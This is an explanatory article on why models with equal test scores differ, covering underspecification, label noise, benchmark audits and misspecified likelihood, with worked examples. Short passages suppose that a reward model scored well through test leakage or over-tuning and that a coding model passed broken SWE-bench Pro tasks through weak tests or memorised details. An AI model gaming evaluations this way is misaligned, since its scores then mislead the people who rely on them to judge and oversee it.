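# Misspecification, underspecification and noisy labels: why models with equal test scores behave differently

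## Predictors, held-out tests and noisy labels

In supervised learning, a computer uses examples that come with answers, such as photographs labeled with the animal they show or loan applications with a record of who repaid, to produce a function that returns an answer for a new input. Engineers usually judge the function by its score on examples they kept out of training. Two functions with the same score can still disagree badly on inputs unlike those test examples, although engineers tend to treat them as interchangeable. This can happen because the family of functions considered is too narrow to include the right one, because many functions fit the data equally well, or because some of the examples have wrong answers.

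In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) started with BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large body of text. They trained 100 copies of it further to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the random starting values of the small final layer and in the order of the training examples. On the standard test for the task, a set of sentence pairs called MNLI, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. The researchers then tested the copies on pairs in which the subject and object trade places. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". One copy got every such pair wrong, while another got 66 per cent right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. An engineer who had only the MNLI scores would have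 had little reason to prefer one of these two copies to the other.

*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) describes the same problem in medical imaging, where scores vary with the random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices) enough to cast doubt on claims that one method beats another.

### From examples to a predictor

Suppose a clinic gives each patient a form with eight boxes to tick (fever, cough, aching joints and so on) and wants to flag likely flu. The completed form is the input, $x$. The label, $y$, is 1 if the patient has flu and 0 otherwise. A *predictor*, or *model*, is a function $h$ that maps an input to a label or a score. Training picks one predictor from a set called the *model class*.

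*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) uses the "or" rules, a small class that suits the clinic. Each rule picks some of the eight boxes and flags anyone who ticks at least one of them. Each box is either in the rule or out of it, so the class has $2^8 = 256$ members. It includes "box 2 or box 5" but not "any two boxes", and collecting data from more patients doesn't change that. If flu does show up as any two symptoms together, the class is misspecified.

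A *loss* puts a price on a single prediction. The usual one for classification, the 0–1 loss, charges 1 for a wrong answer and nothing for a right one. The *risk* of a predictor is its expected loss over the distribution $D$ that produces patients and their labels:

$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}\big].$$

With the 0–1 loss, that is just the probability of being wrong about the next patient. Nobody knows $D$, so nobody can compute the risk. What the clinic can compute is the *empirical risk*, the share of errors on the $m$ examples it has:

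$$\hat{R}(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\{h(x_i)\neq y_i\}.$$

*Empirical risk minimisation* means returning the member of the class with the lowest empirical risk. With 256 rules and 500 old forms, a laptop can try every rule, but several may tie. Suppose everyone in the records who ticked box 2 also ticked box 5, and vice versa. Then "box 2", "box 5" and "box 2 or box 5" agree on every form, so the records give no basis for choosing between them. This is a small example of underspecification. The clinic learns which rule it has only when a patient ticks just one of the two boxes.

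For a neural network, the class consists of every possible setting of the weights, adjustable numbers that may run into the millions, and no computer can try them all. Training starts from a random setting and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce a smoother substitute for the 0–1 loss. The final weights can depend on the starting ones, the order of the data and when the engineer stops training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) therefore analyses the *pipeline*, the full procedure for training and validating a predictor, including the data, the model class, the optimiser and the rule for selecting the final predictor. Runs of the same pipeline can use different seeds, so one pipeline can produce many predictors, as it did with all 100 copies of BERT.

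### What a held-out test promises

Errors on the training examples are a poor guide to risk. A predictor could memorize the 500 forms and their labels, score perfectly on them, and still be useless on a new one. So engineers set some examples aside, train on the rest, and report the *held-out score*, the predictor's performance on the examples they set aside.

The promise behind that score is exact. Suppose the $k$ test examples are independent draws from $D$ and the engineer fixed the predictor before looking at them. Then the test error is an unbiased estimate of the risk, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the chance of a miss of size $\xi$ or more:

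$$\Pr\big(|\hat{R}(h)-R(h)|\geq \xi\big)\leq 2e^{-2k\xi^2}.$$

The MNLI test has 9,815 pairs, so for a miss of two percentage points the right-hand side is about 0.0008. A copy of BERT that scores 84 per cent would therefore almost certainly score between 82 and 86 per cent on an unlimited supply of further MNLI pairs. The example of the doctor and the lawyer does not contradict this strong guarantee.

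The guarantee covers only *average* performance on future data from the *same* distribution. If one MNLI pair in 200 had a swapped subject and object, a copy of the model that failed all of those pairs would lose only half a percentage point of accuracy. Diochnos points out that the theory assumes training and test examples come from the same distribution, and that its rigorous results usually depend on this assumption.

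*Distribution shift* is any difference between the training distribution and the distribution of inputs a predictor receives in use. For example, a clinic faces distribution shift if it builds its rule on winter patients and applies it in July. Data from the training distribution are *in-distribution*, and data from any other distribution, such as the swapped pairs, are *out-of-distribution*.

A *spurious feature* is an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in some setting where the predictor will be used. Word overlap is a spurious feature in the sentence task. In MNLI, a second sentence built from the words of the first tends to follow from it, so a predictor can do well there by answering "implied" whenever the words match. But it will fail on every swapped pair.

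*Inductive bias* is whatever leads a learner to prefer one predictor over another that fits the data equally well. For example, a learner that tries the shortest rule first would choose "box 2" over "box 2 or box 5", but would have no preference between "box 2" and "box 5". McCoy and colleagues suspect that BERT's biases were too weak to decide between such equally good predictors, and that the starting values and the order of the examples determined which one it learned.

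### When the input does not settle the label

If 100 patients have identical forms, with only fever and cough ticked, a predictor that sees only the form must give them all the same answer. If 70 of them have flu and 30 have something else, the best answer is "flu", which is wrong for 30 patients.

The *Bayes classifier* makes that best choice for every possible input. Write $p(x)$ for the probability that the label is 1 given the input $x$. The Bayes classifier returns 1 when $p(x)$ is at least one half and 0 otherwise, and its risk is

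$$R^{*} = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(p(x),\,1-p(x)\big)\big].$$

No predictor that uses the same inputs can have a risk lower than $R^{*}$, which is called the *irreducible error*. It is irreducible only for those inputs. More patients or a bigger network would not reduce it, but adding a throat swab result to the form might remove most of it.

Every label in that example was correct, since the 30 patients did not have flu. A label is *wrong* if, for example, the patient had flu and the clerk entered "no". Somebody could in principle find that error by checking whether the patient had flu. The two cases look alike in the dataset, because both leave identical forms with different labels. The mathematics can treat them alike too. Diochnos notes that a theory in which the true label is random can also serve as a model of noise. Telling the two cases apart takes information from outside the dataset,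 and it matters because the first case calls for better inputs, while the second calls for better labels.

Diochnos also calls the error rate the *risk* when the labels are correct and the *disagreement rate* when they may be wrong. A held-out test always measures disagreement with the recorded labels, which equals the risk only if those labels are correct.

Labels are not always right, even in a standard test. All 100 copies of BERT missed the same 526 MNLI pairs, and McCoy and colleagues think some of those pairs are arguably mislabeled. In one pair, the first sentence gives the share of a hospital company's beds that are empty, and the second repeats the figure and adds "said the report". The first sentence mentions no report, yet the pair is labeled as if the first implied the second, so a careful predictor that answers otherwise is marked wrong.

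People sometimes disagree about an image's label because more than one label is correct. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to relabel the training photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of tiny images. Some photographs show a man holding a flatfish. The official label tends to be "flatfish", but the workers were more likely to choose "man". Both are in the picture, but "man" is counted as an error because it differs from the official label.

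### Kinds of label noise

*Label noise* is the general term for wrong labels in a dataset. Researchers describe it with a table of probabilities,

$$T_{ij}(x) = \Pr(\text{recorded label } j \mid \text{true label } i,\ \text{input } x),$$

and sort the kinds of noise by what these probabilities depend on.

In *random label noise*, the chance of an error is the same for every example, whatever its features or true class. For example, a clerk might hit the wrong key on one form in 50, regardless of the patient. With two classes, the recorded label is correct with probability $1-\eta$ and wrong with probability $\eta$, where $\eta$ is below one half because at one half the labels carry no information about the true class. With more classes, the simplest version spreads the errors evenly over the wrong classes. With ten classes and an error rate of 18 per cent, each of the nine wrong classes is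 recorded 2 per cent of the time.

Human annotators do not err like this, because they make some of the same mistakes. In CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a single worker's label was wrong about 18 per cent of the time. Wei and colleagues collected three labels for each photograph and took a majority vote, picking at random when all three differed, which lowered the error rate to 9 per cent. If the workers' errors had been independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes, the vote would have lowered it to about 6 per cent.

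Part of the explanation is *class-dependent noise*, in which the chance of an error depends on the true class. The workers confused trucks and automobiles roughly 25 to 30 per cent of the time, far above the rate for other classes. If the noise depends only on class, every truck image is equally likely to be mislabelled, whether it is sharp or blurred. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) therefore groups class-dependent noise with random noise as "instance-independent".

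In *patterned label noise*, known in the literature as "instance-dependent" noise, the chance of a wrong label depends on the image. For example, an annotator might recognise deer in the open but mistake deer in tall grass for horses. Because the grass is visible in the photograph, a model can learn this mistake too.

Wei and colleagues tested whether real labeling errors depend on the image as well as its true class. They sorted the photographs of each true class into five clusters of similar images and counted how often each cluster received each wrong label. If errors depended only on the class, these rates would be about the same in all five clusters. They were about the same under artificial class-dependent noise with the same average rates, but they differed under the human labels, with a p-value of about $10^{-36}$. The p-value probably overstates the certainty, since the ten repetitions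 behind it reused the same labels, but the rates also differ visibly between clusters.

According to the 2020 survey, most existing methods dealt with instance-independent noise because patterned noise is hard to model. Researchers have since tried to imitate patterned noise more closely. For example, *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) generates patterned errors from a trained model's predictions and uncertainty.

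A wrong label can also be more common than the correct one. When workers labeled pine trees, shrews and streetcars in CIFAR-100, the label they chose most often was wrong. A predictor that reproduces these mistakes agrees with the workers more often than one that labels the images correctly, so it scores higher if the same workers label the held-out set.

Equal held-out scores for two predictors leave three questions open. The first is whether the model class contains the true relationship between inputs and outputs. If it doesn't, no predictor in the class can be right. The second is whether the data single out one predictor, or whether several fit equally well and the random seed determined which one training produced. The third is whether the labels are correct in both the training set and the test set.

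## What an equal test score does and does not show

Two predictors that each get 5 per cent of a test wrong may fail on the same cases or on entirely different ones. Suppose both answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient at the clinic has flu. Their error rates are $e_1$ and $e_2$, and on a share $b$ of the cases they are both wrong. With only two possible answers, they disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. One predictor is wrong alone on $e_1-b$ of the cases and the other on $e_2-b$, so the share of cases on which they disagree is

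$$d=(e_1-b)+(e_2-b)=e_1+e_2-2b.$$

If each predictor has a 5 per cent error rate, $b$ can be anywhere from 0 to 5 per cent, and $d$ falls from 10 per cent to 0 as $b$ rises. When $d$ is 10 per cent, one patient in ten would get a different answer if the clinic swapped one predictor for the other, but the test score would stay the same. If the errors were independent, $b$ would be 0.25 per cent and $d$ would be 9.5 per cent. Networks from the same pipeline usually share more errors than that. For example, all 100 copies of BERT missed the same 526 MNLI pairs, which make up about a third of each copy's errors.

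An engineer can measure $d$ without labels by running both predictors on the same inputs and counting how often their answers differ. The 10 per cent limit holds only for the test distribution, and on July's patients the two predictors could disagree far more often.

### Sampling error

For a predictor with accuracy $a$ on $n$ independent items, the standard error (the typical distance between the score and the one an unlimited test would give) is

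$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

At 95 per cent accuracy on 10,000 items that is about 0.22 percentage points.

When two predictors take the same test, the items on which both are right or both are wrong cancel out of the comparison. Only the share $d$ on which exactly one is right matters, and if the true gap in accuracy is $\delta$, the standard error of the measured gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d-\delta^2}{n}}.$$

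If two models disagree on 10 per cent of 10,000 test items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 0.32 points. An exact tie is then compatible with a true gap of up to roughly 0.6 points in either direction. If they disagree on 1 per cent of the items, the standard error falls to 0.10 points, and a tie is compatible with a gap of up to roughly 0.2 points.

Papers rarely report $d$ with their scores. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) examines a collection of 400,000 scanned pages that researchers use to test document classifiers. On its 40,000 test pages, the base version of the LayoutLMv3 model scores 95.44 per cent, 0.19 points above its predecessor. If the two models never fail on the same page, the standard error of that gap is 0.15 points and the lead could easily be luck. If exactly one of them is right on only 1 per cent of the pages, the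 standard error is 0.05 points and the lead is almost four standard errors. A reader can't tell from the two accuracies alone which case applies. Neither calculation includes the variation from retraining with another seed.

### Random errors in the test labels

So far the test labels have all been correct. Now suppose they carry random label noise at rate $\eta$. A predictor with true accuracy $a$ can agree with the recorded label in two ways. Either both are right, with probability $a(1-\eta)$, or both are wrong, with probability $(1-a)\eta$, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. The observed accuracy is the sum:

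$$a_{\text{obs}}=a(1-\eta)+(1-a)\eta=\eta+(1-2\eta)a.$$

With $\eta=0.2$, true accuracies of 95 and 90 per cent appear as 77 and 74 per cent. A perfect predictor would score 80.

Diochnos states the same relation in terms of error rates and concludes that the better predictor still has the higher expected score, since $\eta$ is below one half and the factor $1-2\eta$ is therefore positive. This holds even if the model class does not contain the truth.

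Wrong labels shrink the gap from 5 points to 3. They hardly change its sampling error, because the predictors give the same answers as before, which leaves $d$ unchanged. The engineer therefore needs about $1/0.6^2\approx 2.8$ times as many test items to detect the gap as reliably as with clean labels.

When a question has many possible answers, a wrong prediction seldom matches a wrong label, so the second term is nearly zero and the observed accuracy is close to $(1-\eta)a$. The label noise again leaves the order of the predictors unchanged.

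### Errors that a predictor can copy

Patterned label errors are much worse. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no items and 80 of them have wrong labels, all for the same reason, as with the deer in tall grass. Model A is right about every item, so it disagrees with the 80 wrong labels and scores 92 per cent. Model B has learned the annotators' mistake and repeats all 80 wrong labels. It also gets 80 other items wrong for other reasons, so it too scores 92 per cent, although it is right on only 84 per cent of the items.

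| | Agrees with the recorded label | Actually right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 920 | 1,000 |
| Model B | 920 | 840 |

The two models disagree on 160 items, or 16 per cent, the most possible when each has a measured error rate of 8 per cent. If Model B missed only 60 other items instead of 80, it would outscore Model A with 94 per cent, although its true accuracy would be only 86 per cent. If the same number of label errors had fallen at random, Model B would have scored about 79 per cent, against a true accuracy of 84 per cent, and the two models would not have looked equal. A test with ten times as many items from the same annotators would give the same tie with a smaller margin of error.

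A perfect predictor matches every correct label and no wrong ones, so its score equals the share of labels that are correct. A clearly higher score is a warning sign, because the predictor must be matching some wrong labels.

The scanned pages are such a case. Larson and Leach reviewed all 400,000 and judged about 10.5 per cent of the labels wrong, yet the model with the best published accuracy, 98.8 per cent, disagrees with the recorded label on only 1.2 per cent of the test pages. Even if all of those pages had wrong labels, the model would still agree with almost nine in ten of the wrong labels. The 10.5 per cent should be treated with some caution, because the collection came without definitions of its 16 categories and they had to write their own. The error rate ranges from 1.5 per cent for résumés to 31.3 per cent for letters, which are easy to confuse with memos, and people can reasonably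 differ about how to separate the two.

The auditors checked the copying directly on 1,166 test pages they had relabelled. LayoutLMv3, trained on the original labels, predicted the old label for 75.8 per cent of these pages and the new one for 15.7 per cent. A much simpler classifier based on word counts predicted the old label for 56.8 per cent and the new one for 34.6 per cent. Larson and Leach then scored the same predictions against the corrected labels, leaving out pages with no single agreed category. Most models scored higher, and the word-count classifier gained 2.2 points. The two models that were most accurate under the original labels scored lower: LayoutLMv3 lost 0.2 points and a model called Donut lost 0.3. Every model they retrained on corrected labels improved, which is consistent with the models having learned the errors from their training data.

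Other things besides label errors inflated these scores. About 35 per cent of the test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, and the models trained on the collection scored 1.8 to 4.2 points lower on the remaining pages. Most pages also carry a number stamped on them during the lawsuits that made the documents public. A classifier given only features of these numbers got 69 per cent right, against about 6 per cent for guessing. The numbers are a spurious feature, and we cannot detect a model's reliance on them from its held-out score because the held-out pages carry them too.

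### Audits of standard test sets

Checking every label in a large test set takes a lot of work, so most audits use models to choose which examples people should check. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten popular image, text and audio datasets this way. For each dataset, they used a model's predictions on examples outside its training data to estimate how often each class was mistaken for each other class. They then flagged the examples whose recorded labels were least likely according to the model's predictions. Five online workers reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them when there were too many. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

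About half of the flagged labels were wrong. Error rates averaged 3.3 per cent over the ten test sets, ranging from 0.15 per cent for handwritten digits to about 10 per cent for a collection of quick sketches. The rate for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, was 5.83 per cent. These rates are lower limits, since the workers checked only the labels that the method had flagged. When experts examined 1,000 unflagged ImageNet photographs, they found problems with 16 per cent of the labels, though more than half of the photographs with problem labels showed two of the classes at once.

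Correcting the labels left the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged, although people often cite this work as proof that label errors scramble rankings. The ranking reversed only when Northcutt and colleagues looked at the photographs whose label the workers had replaced. On these, the large network NASNet came first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. Part of this reversal was inevitable, because a model that agrees with the old label on a relabelled photograph is wrong by the new one. The choice of photographs may also have helped the ResNets, since a ResNet-50 flagged the suspect labels and suggested the corrections. Even so, larger networks agreed with the wrong labels more often. The researchers estimate that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 in true accuracy if relabelled photographs made up 9 per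 cent of the test instead of 2.9.

Later audits of ImageNet used better labels. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues trained seven annotators, who drew a box around every object that stood out in all 50,000 validation photographs. The team found that about 12 per cent of the original labels were wrong. A third of the photographs showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8 per cent showed no object from any of the 1,000 classes.

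The correction raised the scores of models that had learned from ImageNet's own training labels by at most 1.2 points. The best of them, EVA-02, went from 91.33 to 91.38 per cent. Language models that also accept images gained 5 to 6 points, with GPT-5.4 rising from 72.5 to 77.6 per cent. On the 2,763 photographs that show a single class and had the wrong label, GPT-5.4 was right 46 per cent of the time and EVA-02 only 36 per cent, although EVA-02 is far ahead on the rest. The original labels therefore overstated EVA-02's lead over GPT-5.4 by about five points, though some of the change may come from the new procedure, which accepts any of the objects in a photograph and let annotators see other models' suggestions. Still, the result explains why correcting labels can leave a leaderboard's ranking unchanged. If all the models on it learned from similar labels, they can copy similar mistakes,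 and the distortion shows up only when they are compared with a model that was trained differently.

Label errors are also more common among the items that every model gets wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) uses the new annotations to examine the 1,892 ImageNet photographs that all 66 classifiers in a group got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict, 61 per cent had a wrong label, compared with 11 per cent of the whole set, and only 11 per cent were correctly labeled photographs of a single class. A large part of $b$, the share of items that two predictors both get wrong, may therefore consist of items on which both are right and the label is wrong.

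Label errors matter most in test sets that researchers make harder by keeping only the examples current models fail. In one such set, ImageNet-Hard, 32 per cent of the photographs taken from ImageNet had no correct label in the answer key. Yet correcting the key changed the best model's score on those photographs by only about one point and moved models in the top ten by at most two places. Human selection may also reduce label errors. For ImageNet-A, people picked out clear photographs from those the models had failed on, and Guo found that about 10 per cent of the labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself.

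Language-model tests also contain wrong answer keys. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looks for keys that may be wrong, using a technique from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. Of the items it flagged, 81 per cent were wrong or a matter of taste, compared with 3 per cent of the others. The audit covered reward models, which grade other models' answers during training. One leading reward model agreed with the wrong keys 78 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for its peers. Perhaps the test had leaked into its training data, or its developers had tuned it too closely to that test. In either case, its score on the original keys would overstate its ability.

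### Broken tasks

Many newer tests require a model to produce a piece of work instead of a label. In SWE-bench Pro, a model receives a software project and a request, changes the code, and passes if the changed code satisfies a set of hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, an older test of the same kind, and recommended SWE-bench Pro in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July. By then, the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

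The July audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, began with an automatic filter that flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 per cent of all tasks. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task, and this found 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI's estimate of about 30 per cent lies between the two. It may be low, because neither review covered tasks the filter hadn't flagged. But a LessWrong user who audited the whole set estimated in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* that 15 to 24 per cent of tasks were unsolvable.

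OpenAI lists four faults in the requests and tests. Some hidden tests reject working programs because they require details missing from the request, such as a particular way of writing the solution. Some requests leave out a requirement that nobody could have guessed. Some tests check too little, so an incomplete fix passes. Some requests point the model toward the wrong behavior.

A broken task and a wrong label need different repairs. If a photograph of a viper is labeled as another snake, someone can look at the photograph, correct the label and rescore the old predictions. If a request leaves out something the tests require, the input lacks the information needed to determine the right answer. Someone has to rewrite the request or the tests, and if the request changes, the models must be run again.

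When a yes-or-no item has a wrong label, every predictor that is right loses a point and every predictor that is wrong gains one. An overly strict test mostly lowers scores. If every model fails it, all scores fall equally and the ranking doesn't change. A test that checks too little raises the scores of models whose fixes are incomplete.

The best pass rate, 80.3 per cent, suggests that a model can pass some broken tasks. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 70 per cent, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have benefited from tests that check too little, or it may have guessed or memorized the details that the strict tests require, and the score doesn't distinguish these passes from those earned by good programming.

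FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, is closer to an ordinary test with an answer key, since a program checks each final answer. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The figure rose after people reviewed them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the 12 June update addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338.

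A model is unlikely to match a wrong answer in the key to such a problem by chance, so a faulty key mostly lowers the scores of models that solve the problem correctly. If the faults are spread evenly over the problems that different models can solve, every score falls by about the same factor and the ranking stays the same. In *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the news digest Backlist reports, citing Epoch, that scores rose after the correction and the rankings stayed broadly similar.

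## Misspecification: when the model class does not contain the truth

A model class is *correctly specified* if it includes the process that generated the data, and *misspecified* if it doesn't. That process consists of a function that gives the typical label for each input and a pattern of scatter around that label, and a class can misspecify either one.

If flu shows up as any two symptoms together, none of the clinic's "or" rules matches the true function. Extra records then only make the clinic more certain about which rule is least wrong.

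Now suppose that "box 2 or box 5" identifies flu perfectly, but the clerk mistypes one label in 50. Statisticians compare rules by their *likelihood*, the probability that a rule and its assumed noise give to the labels actually recorded. If the clinic assumes that clerks never make mistakes, a single typing error gives the true rule a likelihood of zero. If it assumes instead that every label is wrong with the same probability $\theta$, a rule that disagrees with $k$ of the $m$ labels has likelihood

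$$\theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{m-k}.$$

For any $\theta$ below one half, the rule with the fewest disagreements now fits best, and the true rule can be chosen again. But if the clerk makes most of the mistakes on badly handwritten forms, no single $\theta$ is correct, and the class is misspecified again even though it contains the right rule.

A class can therefore be right about one aspect of the data and wrong about another. In a 2009 review of a book on the subject by the econometrician Halbert White, Shalizi, in *How to Tell That Your Model Is Wrong; and, What Happens Afterwards*, gives the example of a class that gets the average outcome for each input right and the rest of the distribution wrong. Whether the wrong part matters depends on what the engineer wants from the model. Suppose random label noise flips 10 per cent of the clinic's labels, and a very flexible model learns the recorded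 labels perfectly. For a patient whose true probability of flu is 95 per cent, it will return $0.1+0.8\times0.95$, or 86 per cent. The yes-or-no answer is the same, but the probability is wrong. (With a narrow class even the yes-or-no answers can change, because random label noise can mislead the convex losses that usually stand in for the 0–1 loss.)

### The closest member of the class

*Maximum likelihood* means choosing the member of the class with the highest likelihood. If the class is correctly specified, then under mild conditions the choice converges to the truth as the data grow. If the class is misspecified, the choice converges to the member closest to the truth by a particular measure of distance. White (1982) gave a general account of this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, building on earlier work by Berk and Huber.

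That measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If $g$ is the true distribution and $f$ is the model's, it is

$$D(g\,\|\,f)=\mathbb{E}_{g}\!\left[\log\frac{g(X)}{f(X)}\right],$$

where the average is over data from $g$. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It isn't quite a distance, because swapping $f$ and $g$ changes the answer. If 30 per cent of patients have flu and a model puts the figure at 50, the divergence is 0.082 (with natural logarithms). With the two percentages swapped, it is 0.087. And if a model gives probability zero to something that does happen, the divergence is infinite, as it was for the clinic that assumed perfect clerks.

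The lecture notes in Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) derive White's result in a few lines. Write $f_\theta$ for the members of the class, where $\theta$ now stands for whatever numbers distinguish them. Maximum likelihood picks the $\theta$ with the highest average log-likelihood on the data. By the law of large numbers, that average approaches its expected value, which splits in two:

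$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log f_\theta(X_i)\;\longrightarrow\;\mathbb{E}_g[\log f_\theta(X)]=\mathbb{E}_g[\log g(X)]-D(g\,\|\,f_\theta).$$

The first term on the right doesn't involve $\theta$, so maximizing the whole expression over $\theta$ minimizes the divergence. The argument requires a single closest member and some technical conditions, which White's paper states.

White also warned that the closest member may not have the right value for the quantity someone cares about, and that the standard statistical tests are invalid under misspecification. Suppose a clinic models its waiting times with an exponential distribution, in which the standard deviation always equals the mean. If the real standard deviation is twice the mean, the usual formula gives an error bar for the estimated rate that is half as wide as it should be. White's corrected formula, now known as the sandwich estimator,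 avoids this by measuring the spread from the data, but it corrects only the error bar and leaves the exponential model misspecified.

### A straight line fitted to a parabola

Suppose the truth is $y=x^2$, the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model class consists of all straight lines. With normally distributed noise of constant size, the maximum-likelihood line is the one with the smallest mean squared error. Its slope is the covariance of $x$ and $x^2$ divided by the variance of $x$. Both are $1/12$, so the slope is 1, and matching the averages gives the line $x-\tfrac16$. Its mean squared error against the true curve is $1/180$, or about 0.0056, and more data will not lower it.

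On inputs between 1 and 2, the same line has a mean squared error of 1.34, which is 241 times as large. At $x=2$ it predicts 1.83, but the correct value is 4. Fitting a line to inputs from this range instead would give $3x-\tfrac{13}{6}$, with a mean squared error there of $1/180$ again.

A different misspecified class can score just as well on the first range. A step function that predicts the average of $x^2$ in each of five equal bins between 0 and 1 has an error of 0.0044 there, slightly lower than the line's. Beyond 1, it always predicts 0.81, the value of its last bin, while the line at least continues to rise.

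| Predictor | Mean squared error, inputs 0 to 1 | Mean squared error, inputs 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Line fitted on 0 to 1, $x-\tfrac16$ | 0.0056 | 1.34 |
| Line fitted on 1 to 2, $3x-\tfrac{13}{6}$ | 1.34 | 0.0056 |
| Five-bin step function fitted on 0 to 1 | 0.0044 | 3.07 |

An engineer with a held-out set from the first range would see similar scores for the line and the step function, and might choose the step function, whose error on the second range is more than twice the line's. The best member of a misspecified class depends on where the inputs fall. The two lines belong to the same class and approximate the same parabola, but each predicts very poorly on the other's range.

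### Weighting the examples

*Covariate shift* is the kind of distribution shift in which the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same, as it does when the parabola's inputs move from one range to another. In 2000 the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed a remedy for it in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. If $p(x)$ is the density of the training inputs and $q(x)$ the density of the inputs in use, give each training example the weight $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$. Then for any loss $\ell$,

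$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ell(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[w(x)\,\ell(x,y)\big],$$

so the weighted average loss on the training data is an unbiased estimate of the loss in use. This is *importance weighting*. Minimising the weighted loss leads to the member of the class that is best for the inputs in use.

Suppose that in use the parabola's inputs still lie between 0 and 1 but large ones are more common, with density $q(x)=2x$. Weighting the examples to match makes one at $x=0.9$ count 1.8 times and one at $x=0.1$ count 0.2 times. The weighted fit is $1.2x-0.3$. Its error in use is $1/300$, or 0.0033, compared with 0.0056 for the unweighted line. On an ordinary held-out set, with inputs spread evenly, the weighted line's error is 0.0100 and the unweighted line's is 0.0056. An engineer who compared held-out scores would therefore choose the wrong line, and a larger held-out set would make that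 choice more certain.

Weighting can't help when the inputs move to the range from 1 to 2, because there are no training examples there to weight and the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ would require division by zero. Even where the two ranges overlap, the engineer rarely knows the ratio and has to estimate it from samples of the inputs. Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024), in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*, point out that errors in this estimate carry over into the fitted model and can slow its improvement as the data grow. Their method also estimates the average label for each input, and it converges to the right answer as long as one of the two estimates does.

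### When the unweighted fit is enough

Covariate shift does much less harm if the model class is correctly specified. With enough data, fitting a quadratic, $a+bx+cx^2$, to the same examples between 0 and 1 gives $x^2$, which is also correct between 1 and 2.

If the model class contains the truth, the true model has the lowest expected log-loss (the negative of the log-likelihood) at every input $x$, because its divergence from the truth there is zero. It therefore also has the lowest average loss under any distribution of inputs. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, traces this general argument to Shimodaira. A line fitted to a parabola has to trade error at some inputs against error at others, so the best line depends on the distribution of inputs.

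Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved something stronger. For a correctly specified class with a fixed number of parameters, no method that learns from the training distribution's labelled examples can beat plain maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor in the worst case. With $n$ examples, its excess loss in use is, up to constants and a logarithm,

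$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\mathcal I_T\,\mathcal I_S^{-1}\right)}{n}.$$

The matrix $\mathcal I_S$ is the *Fisher information* on the training inputs, which measures how precisely those inputs determine each parameter. $\mathcal I_T$ is the same quantity for the inputs in use, and measures how much an error in each parameter worsens predictions there. The trace is large when predictions on the inputs in use depend on parameters that the training inputs barely determined. For a linear model with ten independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the trace is 10 if the input distribution does not shift. If the mean of every feature moves by three standard deviations, the trace rises to 100, and a user such as the clinic would need about ten times as many records to reach the same accuracy.

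The result requires a smooth log-likelihood, more data than a minimum that grows with the difficulty of the problem, and normally a single best fit. The most important condition in practice is that $\mathcal I_S$ is invertible, which means that the training inputs vary enough to determine every parameter. If the parabola's training inputs were all exactly 0 or 1, then $x$ and $x^2$ would be equal on every example. The straight line $y=x$ would fit the training data as well as the parabola, but it would return 2 instead of 4 at $x=2$. These inputs would not be enough to identify the parabola, even though the quadratic class contains it.

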